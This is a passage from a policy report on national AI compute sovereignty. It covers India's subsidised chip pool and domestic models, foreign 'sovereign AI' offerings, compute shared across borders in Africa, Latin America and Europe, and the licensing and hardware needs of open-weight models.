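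The IndiaAI Mission originally aimed for 10,000 chips and had 38,231 by March 2026 (*IndiaAI Mission onboards 38,231 GPUs, 190 projects approved*, 2026). After three rounds of bidding, the average lowest bid was about ₹115 per chip per hour, or ₹140 for Nvidia's H100, according to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026). Users pay about ₹65, roughly 70 US cents. The standard 40% subsidy explains most of the difference, as it would bring ₹115 down to ₹69. Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups* reports that companies building foundation models, the large general-purpose models that others adapt, pay nothing for compute.

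India's pool of AI chips is large for a poorer country but small compared with the world's supply. Epoch AI estimates that 660,000 smuggled chips make up about 3% of the world's AI compute, which implies a total of about 22 million chips. If all chips are treated as equally powerful, India's pool is under 0.2% of that total.

Indian users have not filled even the 38,231 chips available through the IndiaAI Mission. According to *IndiaAI Mission* (2026), the IT minister told Parliament in July 2026 that 237 projects had received 9.3 million chip-hours, an average of about ten days of use per chip. The count may leave out chips set aside for the model builders, and some chips arrived late. But in October officials also told Business Standard that Indian demand was too low, and that the government would let the companies supplying the chips rent them to foreign customers at commercial rates.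 For the next 10,000 chips, the government will buy five years of chip time in advance. At ₹115 per chip-hour, that would cost about ₹50 billion, nearly half of the Mission's original budget.

The terms of access explain some of the unused capacity. In *India's AI compute race* (Singh, 2026), a consultant complains of a seven-day limit on leases, which can interrupt a long training run. He also says that more than 60% of the start-ups asking for chips want them for inference. A company running a chatbot needs chips every hour of the year, and it has often promised its customers a fixed price. Omprakash Subbarao, who heads a research arm of the Indian Institute of Science, told Singh that much of the hardware is better suited to inference than to training frontier models. He also pointed to past outages at AIRAWAT, India's public AI supercomputer, and to a shortage of text in Indian languages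 that more chips would not fix.

### What the models can do

India's government received more than 500 proposals for Indian models and chose 12 start-ups, according to its press office, PIB. It is supporting 12 large models and eight small ones. The best known come from Sarvam, a Bengaluru company that released models with 30 billion and 105 billion weights in February 2026. Dhruvaraj (2026) reports in *Sarvam has India's AI edge, but can it survive Big Tech's shadow?* that Sarvam trained them from scratch in India. That goes further than Jacaranda in Kenya, which started from Meta's Llama. A company that has trained a model from scratch can do it again without waiting for a foreign developer to publish new weights.

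Others are more specialised. Gnani is building a model that takes in speech and answers in speech. Prokerala's *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission* (2026) describes a language model and a speech generator, both trained from scratch and launched on 26 November. The IT ministry promotes three smaller models, EKA-1, Dhr 2B and Dhr 5B, partly for use at secure sites with no internet connection, according to Webindia123's *MeitY unveils indigenous AI Models EKA-1, Dhr 2B and 5B* (2026).

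Evidence on how domestic models compare with foreign ones is thin. Business Standard's *Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models* (2026) cites an unnamed official as saying that some Indian models had reached up to 80% of the capacity of leading frontier models. The article doesn't name the models or the test, so the figure means little. A model could answer 80% as many exam questions correctly as a frontier model and still fail nearly every long programming task.

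It is easier to believe that Indian models can compete with frontier models on regional tasks than on general ability. Construction World's *IndiaAI Mission Expands AI Tools Courses and Compute Capacity* reports that Indian models sometimes beat frontier models on regional benchmarks, especially at understanding documents. Foreign developers have less reason than an Indian company to care about a land record in Odia. On general ability, The Next Web's *Anthropic’s model shutdown just handed India’s sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* judged in June that neither Sarvam nor its rival Krutrim was anywhere near Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Krutrim has since moved from building foundation models to renting out cloud services.

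The Indian models are already a plausible fallback for some jobs. If a state government lost access to Claude, it could probably keep reading forms and answering citizens in Tamil with a Sarvam model. The loss would affect its programmers much more. Few services depend on the Indian models yet, since the Mission counted 62 prototypes and 20 deployed products in August, according to *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026).

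### India after the June order

The June order affected India, Anthropic's second-largest market. On 11 June, the day before the order, Tata Consultancy Services announced it would train 50,000 employees to use Claude. Within days Mohandas Pai, a prominent investor, called for a sovereign AI fund of ₹500 billion a year. The Next Web says this would quadruple annual spending, but it is closer to 24 times the Mission's average budget of about ₹21 billion a year. Sridhar Vembu, founder of the software company Zoho, wanted India to rely on smaller and open models, including Chinese ones. In June neither proposal had legislation or a government plan behind it.

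In July, the cabinet approved ₹1.27 trillion for chip manufacturing, about 12 times the IndiaAI Mission's budget, according to Business Today's *Cabinet approves Semicon 2.0 with budget outlay of ₹1.27 lakh crore* (2026). The order probably had little to do with this, because the government had announced the programme in its February budget, four months before Lutnick's letter.

Indian officials told Business Standard in November that they might ask critical departments in the central and state governments to avoid foreign frontier models and agents completely. The armed forces are already building systems with no outside connection, and the government has asked them to consider Indian models. A ban would reduce exposure to another American order, but partly by giving those departments weaker AI. By Hirschman's reasoning, governments should avoid this easy way of lowering dependence. A department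 could instead use the foreign model for ordinary work, keep an Indian one ready, and practise switching to it from time to time.

Sarvam's own behaviour shows how hard a ban would be to sustain outside government. On 17 November its co-founder Vivek Raghavan warned that reliance on foreign models could make India a "digital colony" (Business Standard, *Foreign AI models can turn India into a digital colony*, 2026). That same week Sarvam launched Token Factory, which lets customers use many models, including Chinese ones, on servers in India. Business Standard's *Sarvam faces backlash for offering Chinese AI models on its platform* (2026) describes the anger that followed.

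Critics objected because Sarvam had received preferential access to subsidised chips. The state may also take 1–2% of the company in return for that support, according to Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam*. According to the Hindi newspaper *Amar Ujala* (2026), the government replied that its help was for building Indian models and had not been misused, and Sarvam said the new service ran on privately funded chips. Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan, in *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?*, think the questions to Sarvam were fair but put more blame on a policy that backs a few chosen companies without the industry they would need around them. The launch also suggests there is demand for more than Sarvam's own 105-billion-weight model, since the company would probably not have risked this criticism unless it expected customers to want something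 else too.

### What India still imports

All the chips in the Mission's pool are foreign designs. Business Standard lists the suppliers as Nvidia, AMD, Intel, Amazon and Google, all American companies. The government openly acknowledges this, noting on its Digital India site that such chips are "primarily manufactured in one country".

Indian engineers design advanced chips, but foreign factories make them, and India's new factories will not change that soon. By July 2026 the government had approved 12 chip projects, according to The Pioneer's *Finance Ministry panel clears Rs 1.25 lakh cr outlay for ISM 2.0* (2026). Nine package chips, which means cutting and encasing what a factory has already made. Two will make compound semiconductors, used mostly in power equipment and radios. Only one is a conventional chip factory, which Tata is building in Gujarat to make older kinds of chip.

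CSET finds that much of India's cloud and model development depends on Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and that India relies on the United States for key components far more than China does. CoWIN, the system Indians used to book Covid vaccinations, ran on Amazon's cloud. Subsidising chips for model builders does not reduce a public service's dependence on a foreign cloud.

The Mission mostly gives India time, because the installed chips would keep working if the United States stopped sales. Sahdev estimates that a chip is outdated within a few years and nearly worthless after about eight, so India would lose capacity gradually and could look for other suppliers in the meantime. Buying early also protects against export caps. The Mission's pool alone is fairly close to the roughly 50,000 chips that the scrapped diffusion rule would have allowed India.

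### Nigeria, Brazil and Kenya

Nigeria has taken a much cheaper route. Its government worked with a local company, Awarri, on N-ATLAS, an open model for Nigerian languages including Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba. The developers started from the eight-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3, so Nigeria is in roughly the same position as Jacaranda. It has a copy that nobody can switch off, but it must rely on someone else for the next generation. Few African states could afford to do what Sarvam did, and an adapted Llama may be good enough for answering questions in Hausa.

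Brazil's announced plan is larger than India's. In July 2024 its government announced R$23 billion (about $4 billion) for 2024 to 2028, with more than half going to innovation in businesses. It also promised one of the world's five most powerful supercomputers. Reaching the top five gets harder whenever another country or company builds a larger machine, and Brazil's would almost certainly need American chips.

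Kenya's most ambitious project is a $1 billion foreign investment that Microsoft and G42, an AI company from Abu Dhabi, announced in May 2024. It includes a data centre at Olkaria running on geothermal power. The companies planned to start with 100 megawatts, about 4% of the Kenyan grid's peak of around 2.4 gigawatts, and eventually reach a gigawatt, over 40% of the peak. They meant to open a cloud region within two years of signing final agreements. The 2025 cloud census still found no AI chips in Kenya. When the region opens, Microsoft will run it, so Kenya will have local computing operated by a foreign company.

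Export controls can also delay a state's plans to get its own supercomputer. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kazakhstan, an upper-middle-income country, waited a long time for its first one because of US controls on Nvidia chips. India had the money and diplomatic weight to avoid such a delay.

### Buying "sovereign AI" from abroad

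Countries that can't build much AI themselves can now buy products sold as sovereign AI. Meinhardt and colleagues, at Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, surveyed what Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI sell under that name. Nvidia did most to popularise the idea. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in Paris in November 2023 that every country needs its own sovereign AI. Such sales reportedly now bring Nvidia about $30 billion, or 14% of its revenue.

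Nvidia sells "AI factories", complete data centres that can sometimes be running within 90 days. By June 2026, Meinhardt and colleagues had found them in 25 countries, including Ecuador, Armenia and Vietnam. The local telephone company usually runs the site, as Telconet does in Ecuador, so a domestic firm handles the data and it stays in the country.

Cloud companies sell three different arrangements:

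- **Controls on an ordinary cloud.** The American company still owns and runs everything, but it promises to process data locally. Microsoft lets customers keep their encryption keys outside its cloud, so that they can make their data unreadable to Microsoft.
- **A local operator.** A domestic company runs the cloud using the American company's technology. In France the defence group Thales controls one built on Google's cloud. The aim is to put the operator beyond the reach of the US CLOUD Act.
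- **A disconnected system.** The equipment sits on the customer's premises with no link to the supplier's network, and vetted local staff run it. Malaysia has one based on Google's technology.

Through its narrower OpenAI for Countries programme, OpenAI sells governments a version of ChatGPT adapted to their language and public services, sometimes with a local data centre to run it. Meinhardt and colleagues counted 18 such initiatives in June 2026, six of them for education only. The government never holds the model's weights. OpenAI argues that few countries could build a competitive model, so governments should aim for the best access they can get.

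The US government promotes these exports through its 2025 AI Action Plan, which calls for selling foreign buyers a "full-stack" package. CSET describes this as everything from chips and data centres to models and applications. An executive order that July required the Commerce Department to set up a programme for these sales. The same department sent Anthropic the June letter, so the agency promoting the package could also restrict the AI supply of a country that bought all of it. Chinese companies offer rival packages, such as the one Zhipu is offering Kenya, which CSET says is also aimed at Malaysia.

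Meinhardt and colleagues conclude that the American products can deepen a buyer's dependence as well as rearrange it. A government that builds everything on Nvidia's system would have to rewrite a lot of code to move to AMD or Intel. It may also keep paying for software. Yew, Creasey and colleagues (2026) note in *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* that Nvidia's toolkit for building models is free to download, but using it in a working product requires a licence costing $4,500 per chip per year, or $1 per chip-hour in the cloud. The hourly licence costs more than an Indian start-up pays to rent the chip.

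Stanford's institute has received money from Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, and one of the survey's four researchers consults for Google. Since the main finding is unwelcome to those companies, the funding gives little reason to doubt it.

The sellers still have a reasonable case. A hospital in a country that bars the export of health records can't legally send them to a model hosted in Virginia, so a local cloud region may be its only way to use strong AI. Local sites have also given some developers their first real access to AI chips, after years of waiting behind other customers. A big cloud company has more bargaining power with Nvidia than most governments do. Contracts can also include useful promises, such as Microsoft's and Amazon's commitments to fight in court any order to suspend their services in Europe. Poorer countries should ask for the same clause, though a company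 has less reason to grant it to Ghana than to Germany.

### Two kinds of local data centre

The tests drawn from the exchange points distinguish these arrangements fairly well. The comparison below assumes that the Indian-run cluster stores the weights of the model it uses.

| | Indian-run cluster | Foreign company's local region | Disconnected system from a foreign company |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the cables fail | Keeps running | Probably keeps running, unless account checks happen abroad | Keeps running |
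| Who can change or withdraw it | The operator and the Indian government | The company, sometimes on its home government's orders | Local staff, though the supplier controls updates |
| What is still foreign | Chips, their software and spare parts | The same, plus the cloud software, the operator and usually the model | The same, plus the cloud software and usually the model |

The three differ most when a supplier or its government wants to end the service. Nvidia can't switch off chips in a Tata data centre the way Anthropic switched off Fable 5, but it could stop providing licences, updates and replacements.

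Owning the cluster brings domestic risks that a foreign cloud region would not have. Subbarao complained that researchers could not plan around AIRAWAT because it kept failing, and for a hospital a week of local outages is as bad as a week of American sanctions. The Indian government also decides who gets the chips. It could refuse them to a newspaper or to a state run by its opponents, just as Kenya's regulator closed an internet exchange point in 2000. India has several competing operators, which offers some protection against breakdowns but less against government refusals, because the government pays them all.

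A disconnected system may be a good compromise for defence, but it is expensive and hard to keep current because each improvement has to come from the supplier. Meinhardt and colleagues add that some systems sold as disconnected may not be fully disconnected, and that many European defence agencies may still be vulnerable to a remote shutdown.

### What happened when states nationalised oil

Governments have tried before to take over industries that relied on foreign companies' expertise. Yew and colleagues compare today's sellers of sovereign AI with the American and British companies that produced the Middle East's oil for much of the twentieth century. Those companies held concessions, contracts that gave them exclusive rights over large areas of land. Aramco, then American-owned, described its work in Saudi Arabia as a partnership that was helping to build a modern nation, much as Nvidia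 now describes its projects.

In the 1970s, oil-producing countries gained far more formal control over their oil, and many nationalised it. But they still needed foreign expertise, because their workers had mostly learned to operate particular companies' machinery while the engineering and research stayed abroad. British oil companies ran training schemes to make workers more productive, with little aim of preparing them to run the industry. A government that could not inspect its contractors' work had only "token authority" over them, regardless of the contract's terms.

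Training for AI could go the same way. Nvidia has trained more than 100,000 developers in India, and a developer who knows only Nvidia's tools is in roughly the same position as an oil worker who knew only one company's drill. Yew and colleagues suggest measuring how much knowledge a supplier actually transfers. After nationalisation, Aramco began scoring its suppliers on the Saudis they trained, the research they did in the kingdom and the salaries they paid to Saudis. A ministry buying an AI data centre could ask how many local engineers could move the system to another maker's chips, and then test whether they can.

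The comparison with oil states makes AI buyers look stronger than they are in one respect. Oil states owned something foreign companies badly wanted, and the oil in the ground kept its value while the governments that took over the industry learned the business and hired help from whoever would sell it. In AI, as Yew and colleagues acknowledge, the foreign company supplies the valuable asset. Kenya can't nationalise Claude, and a government that seized a data centre would own machines that lose value every year and that only foreign companies can replace.

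Countries that buy foreign AI may do better than the oil states did at acquiring technical knowledge. Techniques for training a model are widely published, and the engineers who trained Sarvam's model could use most of what they learned on AMD's or Chinese chips. India will keep this expertise only if those engineers stay and someone keeps paying them to train new models after the subsidised chips wear out.

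## Can neighbouring countries share AI compute?

Neighbouring countries can share AI compute, and in Europe they already do. Six European countries are buying a supercomputer in Finland together with the EU, and each will get machine time in proportion to what it pays. Africa has one large, privately owned cluster meant for customers in several countries. Its public schemes so far consist mostly of announcements. Sharing is attractive mainly because it could ease the problem India ran into, where expensive chips were underused.

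### The cost of an idle chip

A chip's utilisation is the share of the time that it does paid or useful work. Suppose a chip costs $40,000 to buy and install, and its owner replaces it after four years, or 35,040 hours. If the chip is always busy, the hardware costs $1.14 per hour of work. At 30% utilisation, it does only 10,512 hours of work, and each hour costs about $3.80. Low utilisation is expensive because a chip goes out of date at much the same speed whether or not anyone uses it.

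Power and staff add to these costs. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (Syed, Silaghi and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips draw between 1.57 and 2.35 megawatts, including cooling. At an assumed 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, that adds 23 to 34 cents per chip-hour, much less than leaving chips idle adds. Even with free electricity, a $40,000 H100 would have to be busy about 76% of the time to match the $1.50 an hour that Indian companies bid for one.

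A small country struggles to reach 76% because it has to buy enough chips for its busiest days. Suppose its researchers and ministries need 30 chips on average, but demand swings by 35 chips (one standard deviation) either way. To cover the average plus two standard deviations it needs 100 chips, which are then busy 30% of the time. If $n$ such countries share a cluster and their demand rises and falls independently, some of the swings cancel out. The combined swing grows only with the square root of $n$, so utilisation is

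$$U = \frac{30}{30 + 70/\sqrt{n}}.$$

| Countries sharing | Chips needed | Utilisation | Hardware cost per hour of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 30% | $3.80 |
| 4 | 260 | 46% | $2.47 |
| 10 | 521 | 58% | $1.98 |

Ten countries buying separately would need 1,000 chips, so sharing saves them about $19 million. Much of that saving comes from the first few partners.

In practice, demand in different countries is correlated. Nairobi is only three hours ahead of Accra, so offices in the two cities are mostly busy at the same times. Training jobs that can wait until night would help use the idle capacity, although a national cluster can run those too.

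Pooling also can't create demand, and India's chips lack demand even though the country has 1.4 billion people. A regional cluster looks cheap compared with a national one, but it will probably cost more than renting from Amazon, because Amazon already pools customers from all over the world. Member countries would be paying the difference for more control.

### Cassava's chips

The largest attempt at pooled compute in Africa is by Cassava Technologies, a company founded by the Zimbabwean telecoms billionaire Strive Masiyiwa. In March 2025 it signed a deal with Nvidia and promised a first cluster in South Africa by that June, followed by Egypt, Kenya, Morocco and Nigeria, according to NTU's *Nvidia and Zimbabwean billionaire to boost African AI capacity* (2025). The South African technology news site ITWeb (2025) reported that Masiyiwa told a conference in November that Nvidia had counted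 only 80 of its chips available in Africa, and that he had bought 12,000, which had already reached Cape Town. Brainstorm, a South African business technology magazine, put the Cape Town site's share at 3,000.

In May 2026 the Cape Town site was still preparing to go live, and Cassava was planning a second one in Johannesburg, according to ITWeb. A month later the machine ranked 36th on the TOP500, a list of supercomputers ordered by measured speed. The list gives the machine's core count, 285,696, but not its number of chips. Each server of this type has two 48-core processors and eight Nvidia H200 chips, which the list counts as 132 cores each, for a total of 1,152 cores. The machine therefore has 248 servers and 1,984 H200s.

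So Cassava had about 2,000 AI chips running a year after its original deadline, a sixth of the number Masiyiwa had announced. It may have more, since a company can run the test on part of a machine. Still, 2,000 modern chips is a lot for a continent where the big clouds offer AI chips in only one country. In a smaller project, Stratos Lab of Johannesburg and three partners began installing just over 400 Nvidia chips in August, according to tech.africa's *400 NVIDIA GPUs to power a South African AI cloud* (2026). They call it Africa's most powerful AI cloud, which seems unlikely unless their chips are several times faster than Cassava's.

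There is less information about who uses Cassava's chips. The best-documented users outside South Africa are charities. The Rockefeller Foundation (2025) announced that Cassava would give computing time to some of the foundation's grantees in Ethiopia, Ghana, Kenya, Liberia, Nigeria, Rwanda, Sierra Leone and Zimbabwe. Masiyiwa said in November 2025 that other customers were signing up. Cassava doesn't seem to publish a price per chip-hour, so outsiders can't tell whether pooling has made its chips cheaper. Potential users may also have little money. Brainstorm reports that 95% of the members of Zindi, an African network of data scientists, work on laptops without AI chips or on Google's cloud-based Colab.

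Cassava is less local than its marketing suggests. Cassava Technologies calls itself a company "of African heritage" and is headquartered in the UK. It owns Africa Data Centres, which the review of 775 data-centre projects classed as Kenyan. Syed and colleagues add that the US government's development lender has invested $300 million in Africa Data Centres. Cassava's March 2026 announcement, *Cassava scales African AI Infrastructure with NVIDIA-Powered AI Factories*, said its service lets African governments and businesses innovate independently. But Cassava also offers customers Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, as Gibson reported for the South African site IT-Online. A Kenyan firm that buys Claude through Cassava would have lost access to Fable 5 in June like everyone else.

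### Money that nobody has spent yet

African governments announced a far bigger scheme in April 2025. At a summit in Kigali, 54 signatories, including the African Union, backed a declaration announcing a $60 billion Africa AI Fund, and the summit endorsed an Africa AI Council "in principle" (TechArena, 2025). The council is supposed to oversee the fund under Smart Africa, an alliance of African governments. The council's organisers missed a deadline to name its members before the summit, then promised to settle the membership in July. The council's structure and powers were still unclear by mid-January 2026, according to News Ghana's *Africa’s US$60 Billion AI Dream Confronts Governance Reality* (2026).

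The fund's $60 billion size is hard to believe. News Ghana puts Africa's shortfall in spending on all infrastructure, including roads and power, at $68 billion to $100 billion a year. At $40,000 each, $60 billion would buy 1.5 million chips, about 750 times as many as Cassava had running in June. The fund would need either contributions that the signatories can't afford or private investors who expect a return.

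In February 2026 the African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme launched the AI 10 Billion Initiative at a forum in Nairobi. eTrade for all's *African Development Bank, UNDP and partners launch the AI 10 Billion Initiative* (2026) says the initiative aims to mobilise "up to" $10 billion and create 40 million jobs by 2035. "Mobilise" usually means persuading others to invest, so the $10 billion is a fundraising target. It works out at $250 per job, which suggests that nobody derived one number from the other. Mdlokovana (2026), in *Africa's $10 billion AI bet*, supports the scheme but thinks it won't be enough on its own.

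The East African Community, a bloc that includes Kenya, Uganda and Rwanda, has adopted a declaration committing its members to a regional AI fund. iAfrica reports that Uganda also plans to host what its backers call Africa's first AI factory, though Cassava has made the same claim for its own. None of these public schemes appears to have put a shared computer into operation.

Southeast Asia's best-known shared effort is SEA-LION, an open model for the region's languages that Singaporean researchers released in 2023. Neighbouring countries can use it, but Singapore, a rich country, runs the project. Brookings' *Latam-GPT and the search for AI sovereignty* (2025) cites it as evidence that cross-border AI projects work when one well-funded body is in charge. Latin American countries have tried to collaborate without a single lead body or much money.

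### Latam-GPT

Latam-GPT is a language model that Latin American institutions made together. Chile's national AI centre, CENIA, coordinates it, and Chile launched it with 15 other countries in February 2026, according to Latin America Reports' *Latam GPT* (2026). About 60 universities, libraries, government bodies and other institutions contributed. They mostly shared text, which countries can pool without agreeing on where to put a data centre. The text included court decisions from Buenos Aires, library records from Peru and school textbooks from Colombia.

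Latam-GPT is built on the 70-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3.1. CENIA continued training it on about 300 billion tokens of regional text and taught it to follow instructions. Meta's licence still applies, according to CENIA's page for the model. The project had cost about $550,000 by its launch (SpaceDaily's *Latam-GPT* (2026)). Tech Policy Press reports that roughly $300,000 of this came from CENIA and $250,000 from CAF, the region's development bank.

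*Latam GPT* (Florez, 2026), a set of slides by the engineer who led this stage of training, explains the choice to adapt Llama. Training takes roughly 6 × the number of weights × the number of tokens, so 70 billion weights and 300 billion tokens require 1.26 × 10²³ operations, at an estimated cost of $360,000. Starting from scratch would have taken about two trillion tokens and $1.2 million. The slides also put the adaptation at six days on 128 H200 chips, which looks optimistic. That is only 18,432 chip-hours, so $360,000 would mean nearly $20 per chip-hour, five times the cost of even the mostly idle chip above. Probably either the run took longer or the $360,000 includes false starts.

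CENIA published LatamGPT's weights on 1 June 2026 without any test scores, so a language-model researcher who blogs as vgaraujov tested the model independently. *What LatamGPT Knows (and Doesn't)* compares it with the version of Llama that Meta itself trained to follow instructions, and with two newer, smaller models from Google and Alibaba. All the tests were in Spanish.

| Test (% correct) | Latam-GPT | Llama 3.1 | Gemma 4 (Google) | Qwen3.6 (Alibaba) |
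|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHOCLO, regional culture (104,847 questions) | 39.5 | 37.6 | 31.3 | 27.1 |
| Trueque, regional culture (500 questions) | 54.2 | 51.6 | 67.0 | 46.0 |
| MMLU-ProX, general knowledge and reasoning | 45.8 | 61.5 | 82.9 | 77.8 |
| MGSM, school mathematics | 78.8 | 88.8 | 90.8 | 86.8 |

Latam-GPT knows slightly more than Llama about Latin America and is clearly worse at most other things. It leads Llama by under two points on CHOCLO and by 13 questions on Trueque, which could easily be chance. CENIA's project also produced both of these cultural tests, and another AI model graded the answers. Latam-GPT lost nearly 16 points on general reasoning. vgaraujov suspects "catastrophic forgetting", in which a model loses old abilities as it learns new material. Florez's slides support this, showing that accuracy on a similar exam fell from 73% to 63% during training.

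*Local Knowledge at a Price*, a companion post by vgaraujov, argues that the region may have more to gain from collecting data than from training models. The weights will be out of date within months, but any future model could learn from the collected text or look things up in it. I find this convincing for Latin America, though training the model also gave local engineers practice that collecting data would not.

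CENIA built the first version of Latam-GPT on Amazon's cloud, and the model now runs on Microsoft's, so the project is no less dependent on American clouds. In October, Microsoft promised $250,000 in cloud credits until February 2027, along with technical help, according to TeleSemana's *Microsoft aportará US$250.000 en créditos de Azure* (2026). CAF contributed the same amount. CENIA has said it will train future versions on a supercomputer at the University of Tarapacá in northern Chile.

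### How Europe divides a supercomputer

European countries already share supercomputers. The EU and participating countries buy them together through the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, which has bought 12 so far. The law behind it, published on EUR-Lex, sets out who pays, who owns the machine and what the host must do.

For the largest machines, the EU pays up to half of the purchase and running costs, and the host country or a group of countries pays the rest. The joint body owns the machine, and a computing centre in the host country operates it. For medium-sized machines, the EU pays up to 35%, and the joint body shares ownership with the host or group. Countries compete to host the machines, and the governing board compares their costs, experience, buildings and connections. A country that wins has to wait at least five years before competing to host another machine of the same class, which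 spreads the machines among countries.

Machine time is divided according to funding. The EU's share is directly proportional to what it pays (EuroHPC JU, 2021), and European researchers, companies and public bodies can apply for time from that share free of charge (EuroHPC JU's *Access to EuroHPC Systems*). The partner countries split the rest. LUMI's *Resource allocation* describes how this works at LUMI, an existing machine in Finland. Each country gets a budget of chip-hours based on its contribution, rather than chips of its own, and allocates it under its own rules. All jobs wait in the same queue, but the director can use a reserve for urgent work, such as simulations during a pandemic.

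In August 2026 EuroHPC signed the contract for LUMI's AI successor. EuroHPC will pay half of the €387.8 million cost, and Finland, Czechia, Denmark, Estonia, Norway and Poland will pay the other half (EuroHPC JU (2026)). The machine should open to users in the second half of 2027. Norway is paying €20.4 million towards the wider project for just over 3% of the machine. According to Sigma2's *Norway joins LUMI-AI, Europe's new AI supercomputer* (2026), this share alone will have more computing power and storage than Norway's most powerful supercomputer. Poorer countries could do the same on a smaller scale. Ten governments paying $4 million each could buy 1,000 of the $40,000 chips. Each could use 100 on average, and many more on days when its own demand was high.

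LUMI's queue suits researchers, whose training jobs can wait a few days, but it wouldn't suit a helpline like PROMPTS, where a pregnant woman asking about a severe headache needs a prompt answer. An African cluster for public services would have to keep some chips free for such requests, which would lower utilisation and raise the cost again. It could use those chips for training jobs that stop whenever a question arrives, but someone would need to write and enforce the rules for that.

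### Power, borders and the host

Getting enough electricity is less of an obstacle than getting it reliably. Based on figures from Syed and colleagues, all 12,000 of Cassava's chips would need 18 to 28 megawatts, about 1% of Kenya's peak demand. But data centres also need backup power. In 2021, Africa Data Centres added four diesel generators at a South African site, which took its backup power above the level that needs environmental approval, and applied for permission only afterwards (UCT's *The wheeling and dealing behind South Africa’s AI factories*). Power cuts also lower the chips' utilisation.

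Countries that share a cluster can choose the best site for it. Syed and colleagues calculate that a 1,024-chip cluster would emit 1,964 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year in Kenya, where most power is renewable, compared with 14,330 in Bangladesh. Cooling it would also take less than half as much water in Kenya.

Partners then need a reliable connection to the chosen site. The volume of data is manageable because a team would send its training text only once, and Latam-GPT's eight terabytes would take about a week over a 100 Mbps line. Outages are a bigger concern. The cable breaks of May 2024 would have made a shared cluster in Cape Town hard to reach from Kenya.

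Laws against sending health records abroad can stop hospitals from using a data centre in a partner country, even when the cables work. One solution is a "digital embassy", a data centre abroad where the guest country's law applies to its own data. Estonia has one in Luxembourg. The World Economic Forum's *AI Infrastructure in the Age of Sovereignty* (2026) proposes a standard framework for such agreements and calls trust a central challenge of shared infrastructure. The African Union is drafting model rules on moving data across borders, according to Infrastructure Brief.

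The hardest problem is that the host can cut off its partners. Rwanda closed its main border crossing with Uganda for almost three years from 2019, and a government willing to block trade might also block its neighbours' access to compute. Neutral management, which helped Kenya's and Nigeria's internet exchange points, would give some protection against commercial rivals but not much against the host government.

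EuroHPC handles this risk with law. The host signs an agreement that obliges it to provide access, must submit an audit of all users' machine time each January, and accepts the EU's Court of Justice as the judge of disputes. EuroHPC also owns all or part of the machine. European governments usually obey the court because they have much more at stake than a supercomputer. The East African Community also has a court, in Arusha, but its members have less at stake in obeying it.

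Two smaller clusters in different countries might work better than one large one. If Kenya hosted one and Uganda the other, each would have something to lose by cutting off its neighbour, and either site could take over urgent work if the other failed. Utilisation would barely fall as long as jobs could move between the sites. Cassava's plan for five sites could offer something similar, although countries would then rely on contracts with a company instead of a treaty.

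Sharing compute does least to reduce dependence on imported chips. Cassava buys from Nvidia, and LUMI's successor will use chips from AMD, which is also American, even though EuroHPC's legal mission includes making the supply of parts more secure. Countries that order together might get better prices and faster delivery than each would alone. But if the US restricted sales to the host country, every partner would have trouble replacing the shared chips, including partners on good terms with the US.

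## Do open-weight models reduce dependence?

Open-weight models reduce a country's dependence on the company that made the model, but not on chipmakers. A ministry that has downloaded the weights can keep using them even if the developer or its government wants it to stop. It still needs machines to run them and relies on others for better models. As of late 2026, these usually come from Chinese companies, which publish the strongest open-weight models.

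### What a licence allows

The Chinese developer DeepSeek published the weights of V4 Pro, its largest model, in April 2026 and a final version in August, both under the MIT licence, according to SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro*. The licence lets anyone use, copy, change or sell the material, without a warranty, as long as the copyright notice stays attached. It has no end date and no clause that lets DeepSeek withdraw it. If the Chinese government ordered DeepSeek to stop dealing with foreigners, copies already in Nairobi would still work.

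Moonshot, another Chinese developer, attached stricter terms to Kimi K3, whose weights it published in July. Under the main clause, quoted by Willison (2026), a company that sells access to models and whose group takes in more than $20 million in any 12 months must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. Interconnected's *Kimi's tightrope* notes that almost every cloud platform that resells models is over that limit. A Kenyan hospital could run K3 for its own patients without such an agreement, but Safaricom, with revenue in the billions of dollars, would need one before offering K3 to Kenyan businesses.

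Some licence terms are hard to apply to a charity. According to BestHub, the licence for MiniMax M2.7, another Chinese model, requires written permission for commercial use and lets non-profits use the model freely for non-commercial research or education. A free helpline for pregnant women isn't research and counts as education only if the term is read broadly, so Jacaranda would be wise to ask before using the model.

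BestHub traces the tightening of licences to Chinese cloud companies selling cheap coding subscriptions built on open models that other firms had paid to train. According to the newsletter Interconnects, Google and Meta have instead adopted Apache 2.0, a licence about as permissive as MIT. Licences also differ between models from the same company. The analyst firm RedMonk (2026) reports that Alibaba put the 27-billion-weight version of Qwen 3.8 under Apache 2.0 but restricted the 2.4-trillion-weight version. A buyer therefore has to check the licence of the exact model it plans to use.

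### What it takes to run one

A chip can run a model only if the weights fit in its memory, or in the combined memory of several chips. The number needed is roughly

$$\text{chips} \approx \frac{\text{number of weights} \times \text{bytes per weight}}{\text{memory per chip}}.$$

DeepSeek stores most of V4 Pro's 1.6 trillion weights in half a byte each and the rest at higher precision. The download is 865 GB, according to 4o4 AI's *DeepSeek V4*. Nvidia's H100 has 80 GB of memory, so the model needs at least 11 of them. In practice it needs more, because the chips must also hold the conversations in progress and companies usually install them in servers of eight. Two servers, or 16 chips, would leave 415 GB free. ApX's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro* estimates that the model would need about 3,100 GB at higher precision.

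The small Qwen 3.8 needs much less memory. At one byte per weight, its 27 billion weights take up 27 GB, about a third of an H100's memory. At half a byte, they take up 13.5 GB and fit on a gaming graphics card, although rounding the weights that far reduces accuracy somewhat.

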